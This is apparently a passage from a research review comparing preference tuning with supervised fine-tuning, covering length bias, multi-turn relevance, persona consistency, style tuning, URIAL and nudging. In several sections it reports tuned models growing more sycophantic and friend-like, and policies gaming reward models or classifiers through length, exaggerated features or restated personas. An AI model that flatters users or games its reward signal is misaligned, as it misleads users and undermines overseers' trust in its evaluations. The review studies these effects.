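Participants completed four trials. They talked about anything they liked, about something important to them, about a controversial subject and about their emotional wellbeing. In each trial they wrote one opening prompt, saw an answer from each of the four models and chose their favorite. They then talked with all four side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated each from 0 to 100.

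| Measure | Generic | Pooled | Personalized | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer chosen as favorite | 22.0% | 28.5% | 31.8% | 17.7% |
| Odds ratio, first choice | 1 | 1.31 | 1.46 | 0.80 |
| Odds ratio, ranked best after talking | 1 | 1.60 | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| Rating compared with generic (points) | 0 | +4.33 | +5.78 | −3.61 |

The odds ratios come from a conditional logit, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to choices among more than two options. An odds ratio of 1.31 means participants chose the pooled model's first answer about 1.31 times as often as the generic model's. The raw shares give nearly the same figure (28.5/22.0, or 1.30).

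In the full rankings, the pooled and personalized models had win rates of 58 and 59 percent against the generic model. The personalized model had a win rate of only 51 percent against the pooled model, so most of the gain came from preferences that people shared. The gain was about as large for emotional wellbeing, which the 2023 conversations had not included, as for the other three subjects.

### How much length and specificity explain

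First answers averaged 355 characters for the pooled and personalized models, 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted model. The tuned models became wordier even though the chatbots whose answers people rated in 2023 had instructions to stay under 50 words.

Participants were more likely to choose longer first answers, with each extra 100 characters multiplying the odds by 1.57. At that rate, the 49 extra characters in the pooled model's answers would multiply the odds by 1.25, which is most of its advantage of 1.31. When Kirk and colleagues added length to their regressions, the advantages of both tuned models over the generic model shrank.

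| Measure | Pooled, before and after adjusting for length | Personalized, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio, first choice | 1.31 → 1.02 | 1.46 → 1.14 |
| Odds ratio, ranked best | 1.60 → 1.19 | 1.70 → 1.19 |
| Rating (points) | +4.33 → +2.54 | +5.78 → +3.26 |

The pooled model's remaining advantage on the first turn is indistinguishable from zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.89 to 1.16. Kirk and colleagues argue that the personalized model's advantage remains after the adjustment because it learned individual tastes beyond length. The evidence for this is weak, since both tuned models had the same odds of being ranked best after the adjustment.

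The figures for whole conversations are harder to interpret than those for first answers. People may talk longer with a model they already like, so length may be partly a result of preference. Even on the first turn, as with the Reddit summaries, holding length fixed can hide a real improvement. Regressions that adjust public leaderboards for length have the same weakness.

To find out what else had changed, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the conversations from 1 to 10 on four traits. They estimated how much the two tuned models differed from the other two on each trait, and then how each trait related to participants' ratings, holding the other traits and length fixed. Multiplying the two estimates gives a rough idea of how much each trait contributed.

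| Trait | Change with tuning | Rating points per unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.0 |
| Length (hundreds of characters) | +2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 |

The tuned models' ratings averaged about 6.9 points higher than those of the other two. By this calculation, specificity explains about a third of that gap, length somewhat less, and sycophancy and relationship-seeking (acting as a friend instead of a tool) together about a quarter. The calculation assumes the traits caused the ratings, which a regression can't establish.

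The specificity finding is the experiment's best evidence about contextual relevance. The scoring instructions defined specificity as concreteness, detail and tailoring to the user's context. Tailoring is a large part of relevance, but a concrete detail can also be padding, and the score doesn't distinguish tailoring from padding. Participants did not rate coherence or stylistic consistency.

Participants said which first answer felt most personalized to them. The pooled model had no information about any individual, yet they chose its answer 1.51 times as often as the generic model's. They chose the prompted model's answer less often than the generic model's, although the prompted model had a description of them. In 79 percent of trials, the answer that felt most personalized was also the favorite. This could be a halo effect, or people may feel understood when an answer deals closely with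 their question, whether or not the model has information about them.

The main limitation is that Meta had already tuned the generic model on human preferences, so the experiment measures the effect of additional preference tuning. If that model's answers were already about equally coherent, further tuning could change mainly their length, warmth and detail. The experiment also didn't include a model trained by SFT on participants' favorite answers, so the results don't show whether imitation would have produced the same gains.

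### Relevance over many turns

A model's style in a conversation also depends on the user, so a single answer shows only part of it. Kirk and colleagues found that, in conversations with at least three user messages, when a user's message was one point more sycophantic, the model's next reply was about 0.15 points more sycophantic. Models also influenced users, but more weakly.

Long conversations with people are expensive to collect, so many researchers have a language model play the user. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o in the role of each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in the same overall order as the real ones, but picked the real person's favorite in only 32 percent of trials, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. When a simulated user flattered the model, the next reply became less sycophantic, the opposite of what happened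 with people. Simulations may be good enough for ranking models but unreliable for studying how a conversation develops.

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, used simulated users to test whether models can combine information from several turns. They took 600 instructions for tasks such as programming, arithmetic and summarizing, and split each into small pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds one fact per turn.

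The 15 models scored 39 percent lower on average when the instructions were split across turns, even though they could attempt an answer at every turn. Splitting the instructions across just two turns was enough to lower scores. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, the models kept 95 percent of their original performance, so splitting the instructions had lost little information.

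Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction ten times and separated the drop into two parts. Where $S$ is the set of scores for one instruction,

$$A = \mathrm{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \mathrm{percentile}_{90}(S) - \mathrm{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Aptitude ($A$) is how well a model does in its good runs, and unreliability ($U$) is the gap between its good and bad runs. In split conversations, aptitude fell by 16 percent and unreliability rose by 112 percent. The models could often still solve the tasks, but their success on any given run was much less predictable.

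The models usually failed by answering too early. They would guess the missing details, write a full solution and then keep that solution even after the user had supplied different details. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns. These are failures of contextual relevance, since the final answer doesn't fit everything the user has said. In a translation task, where each turn added two more sentences to translate, the two models tested showed no such drop in performance.

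These results don't show whether preference tuning caused or reduced the problem, because the study tested 15 finished chat models and no base or SFT versions. A connection is plausible, since longer replies contained more unfounded assumptions, and raters who prefer a full first answer over a short clarifying question could teach a model to guess. Testing this would require comparing matched checkpoints.

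Later work suggests that models already have most of the required ability. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop in performance over several turns to a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, note that even frontier models still do worse over several turns, and describe a way to train smaller ones to do better. A model that sees the whole task in one message acts as the teacher, and the same model learns to match it when the task is spread over several turns. After this training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92 to 100 percent of their single-turn performance. At least for tasks like these, a model can therefore learn to stay relevant over a conversation from its own better answers, without human preferences.

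### Staying in character

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to keep to an assigned persona. The models played a chat partner, a student with a preferred way of learning, or a patient in therapy. Without special training, models drift from such roles. One model assigned the role of a man from Wisconsin who worked at a brewery introduced itself as a search-and-rescue worker from the Pacific Northwest. Simulated patients with depression tended to recover after a few turns. The researchers suspect that RLHF contributes to such failures by making models cheerful. If so, a steady assistant style can prevent a model from keeping a different one.

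Their main score is the share of a speaker's lines that fit the persona:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

An LLM judge $J$ takes the persona $P$ and one line $r_t$ and returns 1 if they are compatible and 0 if not. Its scores matched human ratings on 75 percent of lines in casual chat and on about 90 percent in the other two roles. The score covers facts and beliefs as well as tone, so it measures coherence across turns as much as stylistic consistency.

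Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on simulated dialogues with SFT, then applied either KTO or PPO, both of which used the judge's consistency scores as the training signal. Because this training rewards consistency directly, the experiment does not test whether training on general human preferences improves consistency.

| Role | Original model | SFT | SFT, then KTO | SFT, then PPO |
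|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

In casual chat, SFT alone did as well as PPO. In the other roles, only PPO helped much, and its advantage persisted in longer dialogues. In patient dialogues, the original model scored 0.738 at 10 lines and 0.571 at 60 lines, while the PPO model scored 0.953 and 0.877.

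This is not quite a fair test of imitation, because the SFT data were dialogues written by three chat models and included lines that broke character. Training only on the lines that the judge had approved would have been a stronger baseline. The poor results for KTO, which unlike PPO learned from a fixed set of lines, show that the training method matters as well as the signal.

The same kind of judge supplied both the reward and the final scores, without being given the rest of the conversation. A model could therefore score well by restating its persona without responding to the other speaker. After PPO, a different LLM judge gave the patient dialogues 50 percent for coherence and 40 percent for adaptivity, compared with 96 and 72 percent for casual chat. The researchers report no scores from this judge before training, so PPO may not have caused the low patient scores. They acknowledge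 that their reward could penalize a patient who has a good reason to change.

A dialogue can also be consistent because it is repetitive. In one example, two characters exchange almost the same sentence about the parks of Duluth over and over, and their lines never contradict one another. The persona score fell only because one of the speakers was supposed to live in West Virginia.

### When the style is specified in advance

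Researchers who choose a style beforehand can build preference pairs that differ mainly in that style. Two small studies did this and compared the results with SFT. Preference tuning improved on SFT only in some cases, and human readers did not clearly notice the improvement.

In *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue*, Zhu (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to rewrite plain Chinese sentences in the voices of eight fictional characters. Zhu first used SFT to train the model to write a short plan and then the sentence. For DPO, Zhu paired a preferred sentence that was in character with a rejected one that was accurate but bland, produced by running the SFT model without its list of the character's typical words.

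An automatic style score measured how close each result was to the character's usual writing, and a second score measured how well it kept the original meaning. A combined score counted style only when enough of the meaning had survived:

$$S_{\text{valid}} = S_{\text{style}} \times \mathbb{1}(S_{\text{meaning}} > 0.75)$$

| Training | Style | Meaning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with planning | 0.656 | 0.897 | 0.610 |
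| SFT, then ordinary DPO | 0.731 | 0.860 | 0.610 |
| SFT, then DPO with a shared plan | 0.730 | 0.878 | 0.632 |

Ordinary DPO made the style stronger, but the answers lost enough meaning to offset the benefit. The version that worked better used the same plan for both answers in a pair. The plan's probability then cancels out of the DPO loss, so the model can't lower the loss by learning to tell plans apart and has to learn from the sentences.

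An LLM judge's rating for persona rose from 2.79 to 3.14 out of 5 after this version of DPO, while its rating for contextual relevance fell from 4.81 to 4.77. However, a simpler SFT model that didn't write plans scored 3.80 for persona. Zhu suggests that planning makes the sentences sound too deliberate. Human raters found the DPO model's sentences slightly more natural than the simpler model's, 2.83 to 2.60. They did not rate the SFT model that DPO started from, so the only evidence for what DPO added is the automatic scores and the LLM judge's ratings.

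Catchphrases can raise those automatic scores. GLM-4.7, a much larger model that Zhu prompted but did not train, scored 0.958 for style and averaged 0.614 for meaning. Given a sentence about having no plans for the weekend, it added references to alchemy and a contract with the character's homeland.

In *Probing the Limits of Stylistic Alignment in Vision-Language Models*, Farajidizaji, Gupta and Raina (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write humorous or romantic image captions. They compared SFT on captions in the target style with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model and divides an answer's log-probability by its length. Each preference pair contrasted a styled caption with a factual one for the same image.

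One measure was how often the model gave the styled caption a higher probability per token than the factual one. SimPO beat SFT on this for all three sets of captions, but SimPO trains the model to do almost exactly that. The other, more informative measure used a classifier to decide whether each caption the model wrote was in the requested style. The last column below gives the share of human-written captions in that style that the classifier recognized.

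| Captions | Untrained | SFT | SimPO | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* humor | 57.3% | 91.6% | 87.8% | 96.2% |
| Flickr humor | 11.0% | 46.6% | 97.5% | 83.0% |
| Flickr romance | 0.6% | 43.3% | 41.9% | 83.8% |

SimPO was far ahead on Flickr humor and slightly behind on the other two. The gap on *New Yorker* cartoons is about five captions out of 131, which could easily be chance. On Flickr humor, the classifier classified SimPO's captions as humorous more often than it did captions written by people. The model had probably learned to exaggerate whatever features the classifier associates with humor, and no one checked whether the captions were funny.

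In both studies the researchers knew in advance which answer in each pair should win. The results therefore show what training on contrasts can do, but not what a model would learn about an assigned style from people's own choices. Farajidizaji and colleagues found that performance peaked with only about a tenth of the pairs, or roughly 540 for the Flickr captions. This fits the idea that surface features of a style are among the easiest things for a model to learn from preferences.

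## Experiments that replace the reward or skip the training

If a model can pick up a style from a few hundred preference pairs, as in the caption experiment, much of what RLHF adds may not require human judgments of quality. Some researchers have tested this by keeping the reinforcement learning but replacing the learned reward with a crude one, such as answer length. Others skipped the training and tested how close a base model could come to a tuned one when given a few example answers or an occasional word from the tuned model.

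### How much of the reward gain is length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied PPO to 7-billion-parameter Llama models using three preference datasets, WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. WebGPT contains about 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of technical answers from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of replies written by a model that was prompted to make one reply in each pair helpful and the other unhelpful.

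PPO raised the reward on all three datasets. It also lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To separate the two changes, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide, compared the average reward before and after PPO within each band, and took a weighted average over the bands:

$$\text{gain within bands} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{SFT}}\big)$$

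Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in band $b$ from both models together, and $N$ is the total. Suppose that short answers always score 0 and long ones always score 1, and that PPO raises the share of long answers from 10 to 90 percent. The average reward rises by 0.8, but the gain within bands is zero.

| Dataset | Total reward gain | Gain within length bands | Share within bands | Share with a stronger KL penalty |
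|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% | 15% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% | 57% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% | 19% |

The last column comes from a second set of runs. On WebGPT and Stack, the SFT and PPO answers differed so much in length that few length bands contained enough of both to compare. Tripling the KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, so 15 percent is probably a safer estimate for WebGPT than 2 percent. Stack's share may be high partly because its SFT answers were already close to the length limit.

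These shares describe the reward model's scores, not the benefit to readers. As with the Reddit summaries, some of the added length was useful. On a WebGPT question about which of four mixtures a strong magnet can separate, the SFT model answered paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, the model correctly answered iron nails and aluminum nails and discussed the other options, but it wrongly wrote that the magnetic force between the two metals drives them apart.

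In other examples the extra length is padding. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the SFT model answered in one sentence about muscle memory. The PPO model began with muscle control, moved on to discomfort, safety concerns and medical conditions, and concluded that staying in bed is mostly "a matter of choice and comfort". That conclusion fits badly with the answer's opening, so the longer answer is less relevant and less coherent.

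### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then removed the preference data altogether. They ran PPO with a reward that depended only on the number of tokens in an answer:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest at a target length $L$, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer half as long as the target scores 0.5, regardless of its content. Another comparison used the longest of eight answers sampled from the SFT model.

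Twelve simulated annotators built on OpenAI models compared each model's answers with the SFT model's on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives win rates against SFT, with the average number of tokens in parentheses.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
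| Length-only reward without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the two rewards are indistinguishable on every dataset. Human preferences were apparently unnecessary for PPO to beat SFT by the usual margin there.

The length-only training must have changed something besides length. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight SFT answers had more tokens than the typical answer from the length-only model, yet did no better than an ordinary SFT answer. This result, in the last row of the table, counts against the explanation that the simulated judges simply liked longer answers.

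Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is responsible. It penalizes repetitive padding, which is improbable under the SFT model, so adding description may be the least penalized way to write more. The runs without the penalty fit this explanation, since their answers on WebGPT and RLCD were longer but won less often. Another possibility is that reinforcement learning concentrated the model's probability on fewer words, so that random sampling produced fewer stray ones, but the experiment doesn't test this.

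Despite the equal win rates, the model with the learned reward wrote almost twice as many tokens on WebGPT as the length-only model. The judges gave only overall verdicts, so the experiment does not show whether either reward improved coherence.

The learned reward models were also weak. The WebGPT reward model predicted the preferred answer 61.5 percent of the time, while always choosing the longer answer would have been right 55.7 percent of the time. The reward models for Stack and RLCD did better, at 70 and 80 percent, compared with 59.6 and 63.1 percent for choosing the longer answer. A reward model with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate. All the language models had 7 billion parameters, and the simulated judges may have had a length bias of their own. The results therefore raise serious concerns about reward models trained on data like these, but they don't measure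 how large the problem is in current assistants.

More recent evidence from human judges supports the same conclusion, at least for first answers. In the PRISM-X experiment, the pooled model's advantage on these answers nearly disappeared after adjustment for length.

### What a less length-biased reward can teach

When Singhal and colleagues changed the PPO settings, answers usually became shorter than under standard PPO but stayed longer than the SFT model's. One change, rescaling the reward using its recent average and spread, cut the average answer on WebGPT from 230 tokens to 128. Judges still preferred the shorter answers in 49 percent of comparisons with the longer ones.

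In one experiment with the preference data, the researchers dropped pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On Stack, the resulting reward model was less accurate, at 62 percent, but its scores no longer rose with length. A language model trained against it wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the SFT model's 203, and won 57 percent of comparisons with a model trained with standard PPO. Any bias the judges had toward longer answers would have worked against this model. This is the study's best evidence that preferences can teach something useful apart from length.

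The method did not work on every dataset. On WebGPT, balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy to 53 percent, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still correlated strongly with length, and the language model lost to one trained with standard PPO.

In another version of the data, the researchers added pairs to teach the reward model contextual relevance. In these pairs, a rejected answer to the right question counted as better than a preferred answer to a different question. This weakened the correlation with length on all three datasets without making the reward model less accurate. On Stack, the resulting language model won 58 percent of comparisons with standard PPO at nearly the same length (256 tokens against 257). On WebGPT it roughly tied while giving much shorter answers, and on RLCD it lost.

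To find out why reward models favor length, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently the model ranked each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, its confidence stayed close to zero. When it was confident, it usually ranked the longer answer higher, whether that ranking was right or wrong. This fits the account discussed earlier that training finds simple reward functions first.

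PPO doesn't always lengthen answers. A reward for harmlessness correlated negatively with length, at about −0.3, and did not make answers longer, perhaps because a refusal can be brief. The problem also isn't specific to PPO, since DPO lengthened answers on the three helpfulness datasets, from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT.

### How many tokens change

These experiments test what reinforcement learning adds to an SFT model. The superficial alignment hypothesis is broader and covers all training after pretraining. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in the 2023 paper *LIMA*, after fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples. As Lambert quotes it, the hypothesis is that a model learns its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which range of formats to use with users. In this literature, "alignment" means SFT, preference tuning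 or both. If the hypothesis is right, a base model already has the knowledge and abilities to write coherent, relevant answers, and tuning makes it do so by default.

LIMA was an SFT experiment, and its evidence was indirect. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the change token by token:

1. The tuned model answers a question, always choosing its most probable next token.
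2. At each position, the base model receives the same question and the tuned model's answer up to that point.
3. The researchers find where the token that the tuned model chose ranks among the base model's predictions.

A position is unshifted if the base model also ranks the chat model's top token first, marginal if it ranks that token second or third, and shifted if it ranks it lower. In a comparison of Llama 2 7B and its chat version across 1,000 prompts, 77.7 percent of positions were unshifted, 14.5 percent were marginal, and 7.8 percent were shifted.

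Many of the shifted tokens were in greetings, transitions, list markers, refusals and reminders, such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "cannot" and "Remember". In an answer that named the Chihuahua, the tokens for the breed's name, weight and length were all unshifted. Shifts were most common near the start of an answer. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could write the rest fluently.

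Llama 2 Chat had gone through both SFT and RLHF, so this comparison measures their combined effect. Lin and colleagues also compared Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct, which had received only SFT, with their base models. The share of shifted positions was similarly low, and many of the same words shifted. SFT alone therefore seems able to produce this pattern.

The measure has two properties that make the change look small. First, it gives the base model the tuned model's text to continue, so it tests whether the base model would continue a good response well, not whether it would have produced one itself. Second, it uses ranks instead of probabilities. Suppose two models rank the same token first at each of 20 positions, but one gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.99. The method counts all 20 positions as unshifted, yet when the models sample from their probabilities,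 the first writes that exact passage 12 percent of the time and the second 82 percent.

Calling the shifted words "stylistic" also understates their effect. A word like "however" shows how a sentence relates to the previous one, which is part of coherence. The basil answer at the start of this report failed partly because it misused that word. "Cannot" can turn an answer into a refusal. The token counts are good evidence that facts come from pretraining, but weaker evidence that coherence does.

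### Examples in the prompt instead of training

Lin and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly with URIAL, a method that changes none of the model's parameters. It puts a description of a helpful assistant and three example answers before the user's question. Each example answer opens by engaging with the question, usually continues with a numbered list and ends with a short summary. GPT-4 scored the model's answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities, of which clarity is the closest to coherence.

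| Llama 2 model | Helpfulness | Clarity | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base, simple template | 3.05 | 3.83 | 162 |
| 7B base, plain examples | 3.32 | 4.33 | 87 |
| 7B base, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.81 | 200 |
| 7B Chat (SFT and RLHF) | 4.10 | 4.83 | 247 |
| 70B base, simple template | 3.70 | 4.31 | 167 |
| 70B base, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.95 | 171 |
| 70B Chat (SFT and RLHF) | 4.50 | 4.92 | 258 |

The 70B base model improved by 0.64 points on clarity with almost no change in answer length, so length doesn't explain the gain. With URIAL, both base models scored about as high on clarity as their chat versions. The untuned models could evidently write clear answers when the prompt included example answers.

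Preference tuning may still have been needed to discover the style that URIAL copies. Lin and colleagues modeled their examples on the engaging, list-heavy style of ChatGPT and similar models, and they suspect that this style came from reward models trained on human feedback. URIAL shows that a base model can easily adopt a style raters like once someone has found it, but it provides no evidence about how to find one.

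*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) later found larger gaps when testing URIAL on MT-Bench. In this benchmark, an LLM judge scores an answer and then the reply to a follow-up from 1 to 10.

| Model | Base with URIAL, first and second turn | Official tuned version, first and second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61, 6.61 | 7.37, 7.03 |
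| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99, 5.55 | 8.06, 7.21 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71, 5.09 | 8.96, 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96, 5.04 | 8.96, 9.03 |

Llama 2 70B was one of the models on which URIAL originally did well. The tuned versions of the newer, stronger models led by about a point on the first turn and by much more on the second. Part of the second-turn gap arose because the prompt contained no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues extended the three examples to two turns, the second-turn score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, and adding more examples raised it to 6.71, compared with 7.73 for the tuned version.

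They also compared showing the model examples in the prompt with fine-tuning it on the same examples. With good data, the two methods did almost equally well on the first turn, but fine-tuning was clearly better on the second. Training thus seems to help a model stay relevant after a follow-up, but SFT can provide at least some of that benefit without preference data.

One of their tests varied the examples given to a base model, Mistral 7B v0.2. The model scored 6.52 on the first turn with no examples, 6.99 with the three URIAL examples and 6.94 with only the answers from those examples. Seeing the form of a good answer therefore helped almost as much as seeing the full examples. But when the researchers moved each answer to the wrong question, the score fell to 5.04, and with answers from unrelated categories it fell to 4.13. The model apparently treated the mismatch as part of the pattern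 to continue, so the relevance of its answers depended on the relevance of the text in its prompt.

How tokens were chosen also mattered. When Mistral always took its most probable token, with a penalty on repetition, it scored 6.61 without any examples, close to its score with URIAL. It did worse with more random sampling, while the tuned version scored about the same under every setting. *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a doctoral thesis (Yang, 2026), reports a similar pattern on science questions. Switching from the usual sampling settings to unrestricted sampling lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 70B from 78.0 to 63.5 percent, while its tuned version fell only from 78.5 to 75.9 percent. Some of the coherence people notice in tuned models may therefore come from a lower risk of randomly picking a bad word.

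### Borrowing a few words from a tuned model

If tuning changes only a few tokens, a tuned model could supply just those and leave the rest to a base model. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) built such a system in *Nudging*. A large base model writes until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. A much smaller tuned model then adds one word, and the base model continues.

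The two kinds of model tended to differ where the base model was uncertain. In one comparison, the base model gave its most likely token a probability below 0.5 at only 11 percent of positions, but these included more than 80 percent of the shifted positions. The small tuned models supplied about a tenth of the tokens.

| Models | Large base model | Small tuned model | Large base model with nudging | Large tuned model |
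|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B, 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 (27B, 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B, 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

The table gives average accuracy on 11 tests of knowledge and reasoning. In two of the three families, the nudged base model slightly outperformed a tuned model of the same size. On open-ended instructions, GPT-4o rated nudged and tuned models about equally.

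These results support the view that most of the ability was already in the base model, but they also suggest that the borrowed words affect the answer as well as the style. In one problem, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team, 26 get called back, and the question is how many didn't make the cut. Alone, the base model answered 21. When the tuned model contributed "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's", these friendly-sounding phrases led the base model to work through the steps and reach the correct answer, 17.

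Counting tokens also understates the tuned model's influence, because the tuned model chooses the tokens about which the base model is undecided. Suppose a base model gives 90 tokens of an answer a probability of 0.95 each and the other 10 a probability of 0.05 each. A token with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of information, so the 90 likely tokens carry about 7 bits in total and the 10 unlikely ones about 43. The unlikely tokens are a tenth of the answer but carry 87 percent of the information that distinguishes it from other answers the model might have written.

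Yang repeated the experiment with Llama 3 to study the base model's options at each step. The measure is the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token:

$$B = \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{N} H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)\Big)$$

A branching factor of 3 means that the choice of the next token is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely tokens. In Yang's tests, base models often had branching factors two to five times as high as those of their tuned versions. Most nudges came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor dropped soon after them. Yang concludes that tuning steers a model onto narrow paths that pretraining had already created.

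Some of that drop would have occurred anyway. In another test, Yang replaced the beginning of the models' text with random tokens. The branching factor jumped and then fell again as the models continued, in both base and tuned models. Any model's branching factor tends to fall as it generates more text. Tuning lowers it from the start and steepens the early decline.

### Which stage does the narrowing

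Nudging uses fully tuned models, so it can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning. Yang separated the two stages for a creative writing task, using publicly released checkpoints. In one family, SFT reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and subsequent DPO or PPO lowered it only slightly, to 2.17 and 2.19 respectively. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, SFT again had the larger effect, reducing the branching factor by 42.3 percent, compared with 20.5 percent for DPO. For the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, at 25.6 percent compared with 14.9 percent for SFT. Which stage has the larger effect evidently depends on the training recipe.

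Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the internal representations of base models with those of their SFT versions. A model processes text in successive layers, and in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 the representations stayed nearly identical through most layers and diverged in the last few, as one would expect if SFT mostly changed the choice of words. But when the researchers trained only some of a model's layers on school mathematics, training the middle ones worked best. The model then answered 37.5 percent of questions correctly, compared with about 28 percent when they trained all the layers, while training only the top or bottom fifth did worse. At least in mathematics, the layers that change most are not necessarily the ones where training helps most.

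Disagreement about the superficial alignment hypothesis persists partly because its terms are vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition that experiments can estimate. The complexity of reaching a score $\delta$ on a task $T$, given a model with parameters $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program $P$ that uses the model and reaches that score:

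$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the parameters, so the definition allows LIMA and URIAL to be compared on the same scale. URIAL's prompt has 1,011 tokens. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each token takes at most about 15 bits, and the prompt fits into less than 2 kilobytes.

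Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that a 151-kilobyte program could be enough to adapt a model to perform strongly on some of their tasks, which covered mathematics, translation and instruction following. However, they typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to get the best performance out of a base model. After the developers' own SFT and later training, much shorter programs reached the same level. On this account, the hypothesis is right that adaptation can take little information, but post-training still contributes substantially by making good performance easy to reach.

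The definition counts the length of the finished program but not the effort of finding it. The URIAL experiment has the same gap, which matters for preference tuning because its main purpose is to find out what people want. A rule such as "answer the question first and leave out background" takes a few bytes to write, but developers may need thousands of comparisons to learn that readers want it.

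The experiments described so far test different parts of the training:

| Experiment | Training it tests |
|---|---|
| Length bands, length-only reward and changed preference data | Preference tuning |
| LIMA, fine-tuning against examples in the prompt, and the layer comparison | SFT |
| Token shift in Vicuna and Mistral Instruct | SFT |
| Token shift in Llama 2 Chat, and nudging | SFT and preference tuning together |
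| URIAL against official tuned models | Usually both together |
| Branching factor at successive checkpoints | Each stage separately |

The popular conclusion that RLHF "only adds style" often combines results from different kinds of experiments. The evidence that abilities come from pretraining mostly concerns SFT or the whole process, while the evidence that preference tuning exploits length comes from small models with weak rewards.

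### Lambert's case against "just style"

Lambert rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis. He accepts the LIMA paper's finding that a few thousand examples can change a model a great deal, but thinks the paper drew the wrong lesson from it. Such small datasets raise scores on chat tests without always improving harder abilities. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning, which then help it on other reasoning tests.

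He prefers to describe post-training as elicitation, which draws out potential in the base model, much as a Formula 1 team makes a car faster over a season without replacing the chassis. When the developers of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, revised its post-training and left most of the pretraining unchanged, its average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48. But he expects this description to hold only for lighter training, now that developers devote a growing share of their computation to reinforcement learning.

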